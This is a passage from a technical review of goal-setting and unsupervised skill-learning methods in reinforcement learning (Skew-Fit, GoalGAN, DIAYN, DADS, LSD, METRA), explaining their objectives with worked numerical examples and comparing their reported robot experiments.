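Pong and colleagues first tested goal selection on its own, using a point that moves through four connected rooms in an environment of 11 by 11 units. Every attempt began in the same room. The point went straight to the valid position nearest its goal, with a random error of only about 0.06 units, so it could hardly reach the other rooms by accident. Without reweighting, most goals stayed near the start. With α = −1, they spread almost evenly over the four rooms. The entropy curves average nine random seeds. Because the policy was nearly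 perfect by construction, this result shows that the loop works when the agent reliably reaches its goals.

In the labyrinth, the four-legged robot had to learn to walk while it learned which goals to set. Pong and colleagues compared Skew-Fit with five earlier methods, using six random seeds. Only Skew-Fit made significant progress, while the other goal-setting methods mostly chose goals close to the start.

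The experiment used an α of −2.5, which is outside the range that the simple proof covers. In the four-corner example, this value would give the rarest corner 86% of the goals. With exact densities and a robot that reached every goal, the next round would overshoot even further in the other direction. The robot's store of up to a million past steps probably damped these swings, because each round's goals changed only a small part of it. The experiment is good evidence for practising rare goals, but it doesn't test the theorem.

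The experiments also included three simulated tasks with a robot arm and a camera, each run with six seeds. In pushing, Skew-Fit roughly halved the final distance between the puck and its target compared with α = 0. In lifting, most methods picked up the object at a nearly constant rate throughout training. Skew-Fit's rate rose because a few early lifts supplied rare pictures that the robot then used as goals. Which lifts came first was partly luck, so chance and history affected the course of learning.

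Pong and colleagues compared Skew-Fit with a weaker version of RIG than the original. They report that the original RIG experiments pretrained the encoder on images sampled uniformly from each environment's states, although their own outline of RIG begins with images from a random policy. They left out the pretraining so that both methods would have to learn from their own practice, which makes the comparison a fair test of goal selection. If the original encoder did learn from uniform images, the designers had supplied the variety that Skew-Fit is meant to discover.

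In the final experiment, a real Sawyer arm learned to open a door from camera images. Its hand could move within a 10 cm cube, and the door could open to 45 degrees. Nobody supplied goals or rewards during practice, or closed the door between attempts. RIG began to open the door only after about five hours. Skew-Fit opened it occasionally after three hours and had a reported success rate of 95% after five and a half. Every seven and a half minutes, the researchers tested each policy on five goal pictures and judged by eye whether the door had reached the right angle. They trained only one robot policy with each method, so luck could account for part of the two-hour difference, though the simulated results make it unlikely that luck explains all of it.

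### Other rules for choosing goals

Warde-Farley, Van de Wiele and colleagues (2018), in *Unsupervised Control through Non-Parametric Discriminative Rewards*, use a list of past observations instead of a goal model. Their method, DISCERN, stores 1,024 observations and draws each goal from them with equal probability. At each step, the current observation has a 1 in 1,000 chance of replacing a random entry. Frequently visited states take up more of the list, so the effect is similar to Skew-Fit with α = 0.

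Warde-Farley and colleagues drop H(G) from their objective because it doesn't depend on the settings of the networks they are training. This is true for a fixed list, but the policy's behaviour determines which observations enter the list later. A second version of DISCERN partly compensates by favouring observations that are far from the rest of the list, and it covered many more states than the first, especially early in training. The designers chose to measure distance between pixels, so what counts as variety in this version also depends on what the camera shows.

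DISCERN differs more from RIG in its reward. After each attempt, a network uses the final state to pick out the goal from among four decoys. It is trained to give similar codes to final states and the goals that led to them, and the similarity of these codes is the reward. In the video game Seaquest, the policy learned to match the submarine's position in the goal picture and ignore the fish, which it couldn't control directly. In a task with a pole balanced on a cart, it matched the cart's position but not the pole's angle. What counts as reaching a goal therefore depends partly on what the agent has learned to control, which would not be true with a fixed latent distance.

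*Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Florensa, Held and colleagues, 2017) introduces GoalGAN, which selects goals by difficulty, looking for those that the current policy reaches between 10% and 90% of the time. The policy has little left to learn from easier goals and almost never earns a reward on harder ones. A generator network learns to propose goals in this range, while a second network learns to recognise them. One-third of the practice goals come from earlier rounds so that the policy doesn't forget how to reach them.

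Florensa and colleagues tested GoalGAN on a simulated four-legged robot in a U-shaped maze. The robot's state had 41 dimensions, but they defined its goals only by the x and y position of its body. Over ten seeds, GoalGAN learned faster than a method that drew goals uniformly from the whole space, where many goals were impossible or still too hard. Only about 20% of GoalGAN's goals were in the intended range, but this was enough to move practice steadily through the maze. GoalGAN did badly in Pong and colleagues' labyrinth, but they had adapted it themselves as a competing method, and its original developers might have tuned it better.

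Difficulty can also be misleading. Colas and colleagues point out that a goal may look moderately difficult because the environment sometimes makes it impossible. If a draught shuts the door in half of all attempts, even a perfect policy will succeed only half the time, and an agent using GoalGAN will keep practising. Some other methods therefore estimate learning progress, the change in success over time, which falls to zero when practice stops helping.

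MEGA, the method in *Maximum Entropy Gain Exploration for Long Horizon Multi-goal Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, Chan and colleagues, 2020), favours rare goals even more strongly than Skew-Fit does. It picks the least common of the goals the agent has already reached. *Planning Goals for Exploration* (2023) runs the same agent with either rule, and the only difference is that Skew-Fit draws goals in inverse proportion to their density. In the four-corner example, MEGA would choose corner D every time until another corner became rarer. Skew-Fit approaches this rule as α becomes more negative, so the labyrinth experiment with α = −2.5 was already fairly close to it.

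Pitis and colleagues report that sampling for diversity, as Skew-Fit does, explores too little compared with MEGA. They also developed a version of MEGA for when people want the agent to reach particular goals. The agent starts with its own rare goals and switches to the requested ones as its experience comes to cover them.

### Goal selection in 2025 and 2026

Choosing goals by rarity has not become standard. *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026) reports that most goal-conditioned methods still use a fixed distribution, often a uniform one, even though this wastes practice on trivial, redundant and unreachable goals. Its own method learns the distribution from behaviour in recorded data, which keeps practice goals close to what the data cover. This is the opposite of Skew-Fit's aim, but it makes sense here because the agents learn from the recorded data and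 cannot explore.

*Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026) keeps GoalGAN's rule of choosing goals whose difficulty lies between two limits set by the designers, but it replaces the generator network with a separate policy that searches the environment. This policy earns rewards for finding states that the main policy would find hard to reach. The system then draws a goal at random from the candidates within the limits.

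In other recent methods, the agent's history supplies some of the practice material, but people decide where the practice should lead. The agent in *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps a pool of 512 recently visited states. Every 25 steps it samples 32 of them and pursues the one whose learned code best matches the final goal the user requested. *Learning from Demonstrations via Capability-Aware Goal Sampling* (2026) relies on demonstrations of the task. Its agent travels to a practice goal, then explores from there with a policy that imitates the demonstrations, which keeps its experience close to what they show.

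Some researchers have removed goal selection altogether. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) studies an agent that always pursues the same target state while it collects data. It receives no rewards, demonstrations or intermediate goals, yet it explores. It uses learned codes to estimate which actions make the target more likely, and its exploration comes from trying to follow those estimates. The agent doesn't choose its target, so its exploration isn't evidence that it sets its own goals.

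How often an agent practises a goal doesn't change the best way to reach it. *Unifying Goal-Conditioned RL and Unsupervised Skill Learning via Control-Maximization* (2026) first assumes that goals are drawn uniformly, then shows that many of its results hold for any other goal distribution, because a policy's value for one goal doesn't depend on how often the agent pursues it. The choice of goals still matters because training time is limited and each attempt usually teaches the agent about only a few of them.

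*Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) tries to remove the second of these limits by using every step to update what the agent knows about all its goals. The method was tested in Craftax, a survival game in which players gather materials and make tools. Its lead over other methods grew when the agent drew goals evenly from the full list, including goals it had never seen achieved. But the choice of goals on the list still mattered. For example, making a stone pickaxe became harder to learn when the researchers shortened the list, probably because they had removed easier goals that led the agent towards it.

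## Learning a set of skills without a task reward

In RIG and Skew-Fit, a goal is a situation the robot should bring about, such as a puck in a corner of the table. Mutual-information skill learning starts with meaningless labels, for example the numbers 1 to 50, and training attaches a behaviour to each. The policy receives one label as an extra input. A second network, the *discriminator*, predicts the label from the states the agent visits, and the agent earns a reward when the prediction is good. Backflips and hopping are easy to tell apart, so an agent may learn both even though no task reward specifies either.

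*Diversity Is All You Need* (Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) introduced DIAYN, the best-known method of this kind. In the paper, a *skill* is the behaviour that the policy produces for one fixed label z.

### The training loop

Before training starts, the designers choose the number of skills and the *skill prior* p(z), the distribution from which the agent draws them. DIAYN's prior is uniform, so each of 50 skills has a probability of 1/50. Training then repeats four steps:

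1. The agent draws a skill z from the prior.
2. It acts for a whole episode, up to 1,000 steps, with the policy π(a | s, z). The skill stays the same throughout.
3. The discriminator q(z | s) trains on the states from that episode, so that it gives a higher probability to the skill that was running.
4. The policy trains on the reward r = log q(z | s) − log p(z), which the agent receives at every step.

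With four equally likely skills, log p(z) is ln 0.25 = −1.39. If the discriminator gives the running skill a probability of 0.90, the reward is −0.11 + 1.39 = 1.28. A probability of 0.25 is the same as random guessing and gives a reward of 0. If the state looks typical of another skill and the discriminator gives the running one only 0.05, the reward is −3.00 + 1.39 = −1.61. The maximum reward is 1.39 per step, so once the running skill's probability reaches 0.90, making the skills more different can add at most 0.11 per step.

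The reward adds up over the episode, so the agent can benefit from passing through states that don't reveal which skill is running. In one experiment, the agent started in a narrow hallway that led to a large room. Its skills overlapped in the hallway and separated once the agent reached the room.

The term −log p(z) matters when an episode can end early, even though it is the same for every skill under a uniform prior and the policy can't change it. For example, an episode with the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, ends when the robot falls over. Without the term, a discriminator confidence of 0.90 gives a reward of −0.11 per step, or about −105 over 1,000 steps. Falling after ten steps gives a total of about −1, so the best policy would be to fall at once. With the term, the totals (ignoring discounting) are 1,281 for staying up and 13 for falling after ten steps. Eysenbach and colleagues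 keep the term partly for this reason, and they note that designers can drop it in tasks where the agent should finish quickly.

### What the reward maximizes

Eysenbach and colleagues started from the objective

F = I(S; Z) + H[A | S] − I(A; Z | S),

where S is the state, Z the skill and A the action. The first term is large when the skill controls which states the agent visits. The second is large when the actions of all the skills, taken together, are varied. The third subtracts whatever the actions reveal about the skill that the state doesn't. An observer can't see how hard a robot hand grips a cup if the cup doesn't move, so two skills that differ only in their grip should not count as different.

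Writing each mutual information as a difference of entropies gives

F = (H[Z] − H[Z | S]) + H[A | S] − (H[A | S] − H[A | S, Z]).

H[A | S] cancels, which leaves

F = H[Z] − H[Z | S] + H[A | S, Z].

H[Z] is the entropy of the prior over skills. A uniform prior already has the highest possible entropy, ln 50 ≈ 3.9 nats for 50 skills, so training cannot increase it. The agent lowers H[Z | S] by making its skills easier to recognise from S.

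The last term, H[A | S, Z], rewards each skill for acting as randomly as it can. This helps keep the skills apart. A skill that acts randomly near the states another skill visits will often stray into them and become hard to recognise, so it does better further away. Step 4 leaves this term out because DIAYN uses soft actor-critic, a reinforcement learning algorithm that adds the entropy of the actions to whatever reward it receives.

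The designers still have to decide how much weight to give randomness, and Eysenbach and colleagues set it to 0.1. They varied the weight for a point moving in a box. With a low weight, the skills travelled far in different directions but missed large parts of the box. Raising the weight improved coverage until the movements became so random that the skills were hard to tell apart.

The term H[Z | S] is hard to calculate, because it depends on the true probability p(z | s) that each skill was running when the agent was in state s. DIAYN uses the discriminator's guess q(z | s) in its place. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, writes out the resulting error for a closely related case, in which the network guesses an action instead of a skill. Applied to DIAYN, the same algebra gives

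I(S; Z) = E[log q(z | s) − log p(z)] + E[D_KL(p(z | s) ‖ q(z | s))].

The first expectation is the average reward from step 4. The second is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the guesses. A divergence is never negative, so the average reward is a *lower bound* on the mutual information.

For example, suppose that when the agent is in a certain state, skill A is running 90% of the time and three other skills share the remaining 10%. A perfect discriminator would give an average reward of 0.95 nats in that state. An untrained one that assigns each skill a probability of 0.25 would give a reward of 0, even though the skills are just as different. Training the discriminator closes this gap, and training the policy raises the reward further, so both networks are trained to increase the same quantity. Belikov points out that this resembles the objective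 of a variational autoencoder.

### Running, hopping and flipping

The half-cheetah is a simulated two-legged runner that can move only forward, backward, up and down. It learned with DIAYN to run forward and backward at various speeds, to flip and to fall over. The hopper learned to balance, hop in both directions and dive. The ant, a four-legged robot whose observations contain 111 numbers, learned to jump and to walk along many kinds of curves, but none of its skills moved it in a straight line. Eysenbach and colleagues report that changing the random seed made little difference.

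They then scored each skill with the standard benchmark rewards, which training had not used. Some half-cheetah and hopper skills did well. The best hopper skills earned at least 1,000, while standard algorithms earn between 1,000 and 3,000 when they train on that reward directly. But a hopper can earn 1,000 just by standing for the whole episode, so this score alone doesn't show that it learned to hop. Researchers also still need the task reward after training to find the best skill in the set.

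An ant that does nothing earns nearly 1,000 because the benchmark includes a survival bonus, and no learned ant skill earned more. The difference between the bodies probably comes from how many ways they can move. The half-cheetah can only run forward or backward, so running forward is one of the most obvious ways for a skill to be recognisable. The ant can move in any direction across a plane, and the discriminator can recognise an arc as easily as a straight line, so the objective doesn't favour the straight line that a person would probably want.

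Eysenbach and colleagues reused the skills in three ways. First, they took the skill with the highest task reward and continued training it on that reward. Averaged over five seeds, the half-cheetah, hopper and ant all learned faster this way than from random starting weights. The comparison leaves out the steps used to learn the skills, on the assumption that steps without a reward need not be counted or that they can be divided among many later tasks.

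They also trained a second policy to choose which skill to run next. It chose a skill every 10 steps for the half-cheetah, on a course with 25 cm hurdles, and every 100 steps for the ant, which had to visit five waypoints at the corners of a square with 4-metre sides. In both tasks, this worked better than three standard methods that learned without a set of skills. The ant did even better when the designers restricted the discriminator's inputs.

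The last use was imitation. The agent uses the discriminator to find the skill most likely to have produced an expert's sequence of states, then runs that skill. This works only when the expert's behaviour is close to a skill the agent has already learned. The half-cheetah could copy an expert standing upright, flipping and falling on its face, but it failed to copy a handstand.

### Fixing or learning the skill prior

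DIAYN's main predecessor, *Variational Intrinsic Control* (Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra, 2016), lets the agent learn the prior over skills as well as the skills themselves. It calls skills "options" and measures the mutual information between an option and the state in which it ends, or how well the option can be inferred from that state. The maximum of this mutual information is the agent's *empowerment*. In the paper's main algorithm, the agent chooses an option more often if it earned a high reward.

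They give an example of why a uniform prior can be wasteful. Suppose option 1 always leads to one state, and options 2 and 3 both always lead to another. Under a uniform prior, the agent reaches the second state two-thirds of the time, and the mutual information is 0.64 nats. If the agent instead uses option 1 half the time and either of the others the rest of the time, the mutual information rises to 0.69 nats, the maximum for two outcomes, even if it never uses option 3.

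Eysenbach and colleagues saw a danger in this. Skills need practice to improve, and the prior determines how much practice each one gets. If the agent favours skills that are already distinct, the others may never become distinct. The researchers call this the "Matthew effect", after Robert Merton's 1968 article on how scientific recognition goes to those who already have it.

To test it, they added a learned prior to DIAYN. After each round of training, the new prior gives each skill a probability proportional to exp(ℓ(z)), where ℓ(z) is the average of log q(z | s) over the states the skill visits. This prior maximizes H[Z] − H[Z | S] if the skills and the discriminator stay fixed. The table shows one update with invented confidences. The effective number of skills is exp(H[Z]), which equals the actual number when all skills are equally likely.

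| | Skill A | Skill B | Skill C | Skill D | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical discriminator confidence | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.05 | |
| Prior before the update | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 4.0 |
| Prior after the update | 0.62 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 2.8 |

Skill D now gets 3% of the episodes instead of 25%, although it needs the most practice. The discriminator will also be trained mostly on data from skill A, so it will lean towards A in ambiguous states, which can lower its confidence in D again.

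In the experiments, the agent started with 50 skills. When it learned the prior over skills, the effective number of skills fell about tenfold. Eysenbach and colleagues plotted this drop for the half-cheetah and for two simpler tasks, balancing a pole and driving an underpowered car up a hill, with three seeds each.

This measure depends only on how often the agent draws each skill. A fixed uniform prior would score 50 even if all 50 skills did the same thing, so the plots don't prove that DIAYN's skills were more varied. The imitation tests are better evidence for that. Over 600 tasks, DIAYN copied the target behaviour more closely than either the version with a learned prior or a version with only five skills. The targets came from another run of DIAYN, which may have given DIAYN a slight advantage.

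The comparison also did not use Gregor and colleagues' original program. The version that Eysenbach and colleagues label "VIC" is their own method with a learned prior. *Variational Option Discovery Algorithms* (2018) notes that the original prior also depends on the agent's starting state and has an extra term to keep its entropy high, which should work against a collapse. Gregor and colleagues also say that designers can keep the prior fixed, as Gregor's team did in its first experiment. In that experiment, the agent learned 30 equally likely options that each reached a different part of a grid, even though random pushes disturbed a fifth of the agent's steps.

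Gregor and colleagues themselves report two other problems. Their algorithm failed when they replaced a simple linear model with neural networks, unless they alternated between training the policy with the reward fixed and updating the reward with the policy fixed. It also discouraged exploration. When the agent reaches a new state, the discriminator hasn't yet learned which option leads there, so the reward is low and the agent learns to stay away. *Intrinsically motivated option learning* (2022) makes the same criticism. DIAYN's reward also contains log q(z | s), so fixing the prior doesn't remove this problem.

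The collapse still matters to the question of who authors a goal space, because letting the learner also choose the prior made its repertoire smaller. The designers preserved the variety by fixing the prior themselves, and later researchers often did the same. *IR-VIC* (2019), for example, builds on Gregor and colleagues' objective but keeps the prior fixed, citing DIAYN.

Fixing the prior also means choosing the number of skills in advance. *Variational Intrinsic Control Revisited* (2020) points out that this limits how many the agent can learn, and that the right number depends on facts about the environment that the designers may not know. With 50 skills, the mutual information can't exceed 3.9 nats. Gregor and colleagues' second algorithm has no list of labels and infers the agent's individual actions from the final observation. In a grid of four rooms, it reached 6.0 nats, equivalent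 to about 400 distinguishable end points.

A learned prior does not have to collapse, either. In *Hierarchical Empowerment* (2023), simulated agents set goal positions within a box, and learn where to centre the box and how wide to make it. The entropy term in the objective rewards a larger box, but only if the policy can reach the positions inside. This prior probably avoids the collapse seen in the DIAYN experiment because the policy also practises goals just outside the current box. The agent can therefore practise a goal before adding it to the distribution, whereas a skill that loses probability under DIAYN's learned prior gets less and less practice.

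With four stacked levels of control, this agent learned to reach goals across an area of 800 by 800 units, compared with 4 by 4 for the DIAYN ant's waypoints. The agent controlled the size of its goal space, but the designers had decided that goals would be positions of the robot's torso within a box, a shape that doesn't suit a maze or a space of images. The method also needs a model of how the environment responds to actions.

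### When a skill counts as a goal

A DIAYN skill has both parts of a goal as Colas and colleagues define it, a code, z, and a measure of progress, log q(z | s) − log p(z), which differs between skills. For example, the goal of skill 7 is to be in states that the discriminator classifies as skill 7. Gregor and colleagues had already described their work as a way of learning goals, which earlier research had assumed someone would supply.

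Choi, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Variational Empowerment as Representation Learning for Goal-Based Reinforcement Learning*, make the connection exact. They show that ordinary goal-reaching and DIAYN both maximize

E[log q(z | s) − log p(z)],

and differ only in what z is, how the agent draws it and what form q takes. To get ordinary goal-reaching, let z be a target state and fix q as a bell-shaped distribution around the current state s, with spread σ. The logarithm of this distribution is

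log q(z | s) = −‖z − s‖² / (2σ²) + constant,

so the reward is the squared distance to the target with a minus sign. If σ is 5 cm, a puck 5 cm from its target earns −0.5 and a puck 10 cm away earns −2, plus the constant. To get DIAYN, let z be one of N labels and let a neural network learn q. The engineer's ruler and DIAYN's discriminator therefore do the same job.

The fixed distribution usually matches the true probabilities poorly, so the bound it gives is loose, but its reward stays the same throughout training. DIAYN's discriminator can fit the true probabilities much better, but the reward changes whenever the discriminator is updated, so a skill's goal may shift while the agent is trying to reach it.

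A learned discriminator can also give a weak signal early in training. *Hierarchical Empowerment* explains that while the skills all wander around the starting point, the discriminator can't tell them apart, so the reward barely changes from state to state and does little to separate them. A fixed distance always points towards the target, even if the skills overlap. In that paper's run of DIAYN with continuous skills, the discriminator's spread never shrank, which suggests that the skills never learned to target particular states.

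Choi and colleagues also tried a method between the two extremes, in which the agent learns only the spread of the bell-shaped distribution in each direction. They tested it on a simulated point that random forces pushed in some directions. In a two-dimensional version, the learned spread was 0.37 in the undisturbed direction and 1.65 in the disturbed one, so misses in the undisturbed direction were penalized more. With ten dimensions, the point reached its goals in the undisturbed direction faster than with a fixed spread. The relative penalty for a miss in each direction therefore depends on what the agent has managed to control, although the designers added the random forces.

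A more flexible discriminator can make skills harder to learn. A neural network can learn to recognise the almost random movements of an untrained policy, and the boundaries it then draws between skills may be jagged and difficult for the policy to learn from. Choi and colleagues reduced this problem with *spectral normalisation*, which limits how sharply the discriminator's output changes between nearby states.

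Despite this common mathematics, a skill may not be a goal that the agent can represent as a target. A user can ask a goal-reaching agent to put the puck at the point (10, 5), and the policy receives those two numbers. DIAYN's policy receives only a skill number, such as 7, and nobody can say before training what that skill will do. After training, the discriminator can connect states to skills. Choi and colleagues propose a test called *latent goal reaching*, in which they give the discriminator a target state, run the skill it infers and measure how far from the target the agent ends up.

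An agent with 50 skills has only 50 possible responses to any request. Suppose the discriminator is 99% sure of skill 7 whenever the puck is on the left half of the table. The reward is then the same throughout that half, so a user who asks for the puck in the left-hand corner may get it anywhere on the left. For a skill to serve as a target, z must distinguish the desired state from its neighbours, and the policy must be able to reach that state.

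Adding more labels, an obvious remedy, worked poorly in DIAYN. Choi and colleagues measured how often the discriminator identified the right skill after 10 million steps of training. Accuracy fell from 96% with 10 skills to 18% with 1,000 for the half-cheetah, and from 81% to 0.5% for the ant. They then adapted relabelling, which RIG also uses, by replacing the original skill label of an attempt with the one the discriminator infers from its final state. With 1,000 skills, this raised accuracy for a simulated humanoid from 10% to 76%.

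But relabelling made the humanoid worse at reaching targets. When Choi and colleagues tested how well it could match the velocities of states from expert policies, the average squared error rose from 0.33 to 1.57. The half-cheetah improved on both measures, so relabelling doesn't always have this effect. Still, the humanoid result shows that an agent's skills can become much easier to recognise without becoming more useful for producing the state that someone wants.

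### Skills with predictable outcomes

Someone who wants the ant at a particular spot needs to know where each skill will take it. DIAYN's discriminator infers the skill from the state but doesn't predict the state from the skill. Sharma, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamics-Aware Unsupervised Discovery of Skills*, introduced DADS, which learns this prediction along with the skills. It maximizes

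I(S′; Z | S) = H(S′ | S) − H(S′ | S, Z),

where S′ is the next state. The first term is large when the skills as a group move the agent in many different ways, and the second is small when each skill moves it in a predictable way.

A network q(s′ | s, z) predicts the next state s′ from the current state s and the skill z. The reward is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability density the network gives the actual next state under the current skill to the average density it gives that state under skills drawn at random from the prior. If the first density is four times the second, the reward is ln 4 ≈ 1.39. Here too, the designers specify the prior.

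DADS's objective discourages the flips that DIAYN's half-cheetah learned, because it is hard to predict how the robot will land. With DADS, the ant also rarely flipped over, and the humanoid learned stable ways of walking. DADS can use continuous skills as well as numbered ones. When two continuous numbers specified the ant's skill, its walking direction changed smoothly with them, so a user could steer it by small adjustments.

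Sharma and colleagues also compared DADS with DIAYN on the ant. The path produced by a single DIAYN skill varied widely between attempts, while DADS paths stayed closer together. They then trained the same kind of controller to combine each set of skills and reach goals up to 15 metres away along each axis. It succeeded only with the DADS skills. Eysenbach and colleagues' ant had reached its waypoints, but those waypoints were only 4 metres apart along the sides of the square, so variation between attempts had less distance to build up.

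DADS can use a planner instead of a trained controller. The planner simulates sequences of skills with the prediction network, chooses the sequence with the best predicted result, runs its first skill for a while and then plans again. Sharma and colleagues compared the planner with a goal-reaching agent that had trained on goals within 10 metres along each axis. When the goals were further away, the agent's performance dropped suddenly, while the planner's declined gradually. The designers had helped by limiting the prediction network to the ant's x and y position, the only coordinates that mattered for the task.

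## Correcting a skill space that comes out trivial or unwanted

When designers don't restrict the inputs in this way, mutual-information skill learning often produces skills that nobody has a use for. Some are trivial, such as standing still in fifty slightly different poses. Others are elaborate but unwanted, such as flipping over or running into a hazard. Researchers mainly deal with trivial skills by rewarding skills that cover more distance, and with unwanted ones by adding human knowledge, which can also help with trivial ones.

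### Why trivial differences score well

An agent in a corridor of 100 cells has two equally likely skills. If one skill stays in cell 1 and the other in cell 2, the agent's position always reveals which skill is running, so H(Z | S) is 0 and the mutual information is H(Z) = ln 2 = 0.69 nats. The result is the same if the second skill stays in cell 100 instead. The formula contains the probabilities of the cells but not the distances between them, so shuffling the cells would leave the mutual information unchanged.

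An agent that starts in cell 1 needs one step to reach cell 2 and 99 steps to reach cell 100. Trial and error will almost certainly find the nearby solution first, and after that the agent has no reason to go further. DIAYN's bonus for random actions pushes neighbouring skills apart a little, but a gap of a few cells would be enough to earn it.

Mutual information also doesn't measure how much ground each skill covers. *Exploration by Learning Diverse Skills through Successor State Measures* (Le Tolguenec, Teichteil-Konigsbuch and colleagues, 2024) compares two sets of four skills in a grid maze. In one set, each skill stays in a single cell of its own. In the other, each skill divides its time equally between two cells of its own, so the set covers eight cells instead of four. This raises H(S) from ln 4 to ln 8, but it also raises H(S | Z) from 0 to ln 2, so the mutual information, H(S)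 − H(S | Z), is ln 4 in both cases.

Simulated robots do find the trivial solutions. *Learning Task Agnostic Skills with Data-driven Guidance* (Klemsdal, Herland and Murad, 2021) shows six half-cheetah skills that each hold a different pose and shake slightly. The discriminator could tell them apart with over 90% accuracy. Of the 50 skills in a typical DIAYN run, the middle half ended between 0.1 units behind and 0.3 units ahead of the starting point after 1,000 steps. The best skill travelled about 77 units forward, so DIAYN does find running, but only in a small minority of its skills.

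### Limiting how far the code can move

Park, Choi and colleagues (2022) report the same problem with the ant in *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery*. When they trained it using DIAYN with continuous skills, it learned only to pose on the spot, although Eysenbach and colleagues' ant had learned to walk in curves with numbered skills. Their method, LSD, gives every state s a code φ(s), as RIG's encoder does for images, and treats each skill z as a direction in the space of codes.

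They start from the mutual-information reward used by Gregor and colleagues. If the discriminator guesses the skill from the difference between the codes of the first state s₀ and the last state s_T, the reward works out as

(φ(s_T) − φ(s₀)) · z − ½‖φ(s_T) − φ(s₀)‖² + constant.

The first term is large when the code moves far in the direction of the skill. The second penalises long movements. LSD drops the second term and requires instead that, for any two states x and y,

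‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ ‖x − y‖.

This limit, called a *Lipschitz constraint*, prevents the network from raising the score by multiplying every code by a large number while the robot stands still. The score can keep rising only if the robot travels further.

In the corridor, let the code be a single number and the two skills be +1 and −1. The average score is half the difference between the codes of the two final cells. It is at most 0.5 when the skills end in cells 1 and 2, but can reach 49.5 when they end in cells 1 and 100.

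LSD also makes it easier to use a skill as a goal. When a user supplies a target state, the agent picks the skill that points from the code of the current state towards the code of the target. This works from any starting state without further training, so the agent can follow several targets in a row. Park and colleagues report that LSD covered more states than earlier methods in five simulated environments and scored best on seven later tasks, including one in which a humanoid had to reach a series of goals.

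But LSD measures distance in the raw numbers of the state. If the state lists position in metres and joint angles in radians, a metre of travel counts as much as a radian of knee bend only because of the units chosen. With images, LSD would measure distance between pixel values, which is a poor guide to how far apart two scenes are.

Controllability-aware skill discovery, a 2023 method with the same first author as LSD, uses a distance that the agent learns. According to *COLLIE* (Luan, Mu and colleagues, 2026), the method estimates the probability of each transition and uses its negative logarithm as the distance. A transition with an estimated probability of 0.5 has a distance of 0.69, and one with a probability of 0.01 has a distance of 4.61. The agent therefore gains most from changes it has rarely managed to make, and its past practice affects the distance as well as the skills.

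### METRA and distance in time steps

*METRA* (Park, Rybkin and Levine, 2023) measures distance by the smallest number of time steps the agent needs to get from one state to another. Cells 1 and 100 are 99 steps apart, whether the agent sees a cell number or a camera image.

Their argument starts from another way of writing mutual information,

I(S; Z) = D_KL(p(s, z) ‖ p(s)p(z)).

Mutual information is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the actual joint distribution of states and skills and the one they would have if they were independent. METRA replaces this divergence with the *Wasserstein distance*, the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved multiplied by how far it moves. The measure therefore takes into account how far apart states are.

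The Wasserstein distance is hard to calculate directly. A standard identity turns it into a search for a function f(s, z) that gives high scores to states and skills that occur together and lower scores to random pairs. Park and colleagues write f as the product of a state code and a skill code, consider only the final state of each episode, and use z itself as the skill code. The result is

maximize E[Σ (φ(s_{t+1}) − φ(s_t)) · z], subject to ‖φ(s) − φ(s′)‖ ≤ 1,

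where the sum runs over the steps of an episode and the limit applies to every pair of states s and s′ that are one step apart. The agent's reward is therefore the same as in LSD, and only the limit on the codes has changed. Since one step can move the code by at most 1, a journey that needs 99 steps can move it by at most 99.

Training follows the same loop as in DIAYN, with the codes in place of the discriminator. The designers choose how many numbers each code contains. With only two, the network scores best by using them for whatever takes the agent longest to traverse. A robot can change the angle of a knee in a few time steps, but it can keep walking across the floor for hundreds, so the codes will mostly record its location on the floor. The skills then move it in different directions rather than covering every possible leg pose.

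This partly solves a problem with Skew-Fit, where whether goals were evenly spread depended on the coordinates or the camera's position. The number of steps between two puck positions is the same from any camera angle, as long as the positions look different in the image. The designers still affect the distances when they choose the robot's motors, but they don't have to decide how much a pixel or a radian counts toward the distance.

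Park and colleagues report that METRA was the first unsupervised method to learn varied ways of moving a simulated quadruped and humanoid from camera images. Luan and colleagues later compared earlier methods, including DIAYN, LSD and METRA, in an open area with a hazardous hole. They divided the floor into squares and scored each method by the number of safe squares visited minus the number of unsafe ones. With an ant, DIAYN scored about 4, LSD 933 and METRA 1,179, averaged over five seeds. With a humanoid that learned from images, DIAYN and LSD each scored 4 and METRA scored 22.

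### Whether METRA has left mutual information behind

Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (2024) argue in *Can a MISL Fly?* (MISL stands for "mutual information skill learning") that METRA's success doesn't require a Wasserstein distance. They first point out that METRA's program does not enforce the limit as written. It uses one penalty weight for all pairs of neighbouring states, so it controls only the average squared movement of the code. After 20 million steps with the ant, this average was 0.988, close to the 1 that their analysis predicts, but individual steps varied and some exceeded the limit. METRA's codes therefore follow the number of steps only approximately.

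They then show that METRA learns its codes in nearly the same way as *contrastive learning*, which trains a network to match items that belong together and separate those that don't. Here the items are a skill and the movement it produces. For a movement d = φ(s′) − φ(s), the contrastive objective is the average of

d · z − ln E[exp(d · z′)],

where z is the skill that was running and z′ is a skill drawn at random. This average is a lower bound on the mutual information between skills and transitions. METRA's penalty on the size of d is approximately equal to the second term, so its codes come close to maximizing mutual information after all.

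The policy is different because METRA rewards it only for the first term. With the two corridor skills, +1 and −1, the effect is easy to calculate when the movement is in the right direction.

| Movement of the code | Both terms | First term only |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.57 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 3 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 10 |

With both terms, the score levels off at ln 2, the same limit that made cells 2 and 100 equally good. Without the second term, a larger movement always scores higher. Zheng and colleagues therefore call the second term "anti-exploration" and interpret METRA's policy objective as mutual information plus an exploration bonus.

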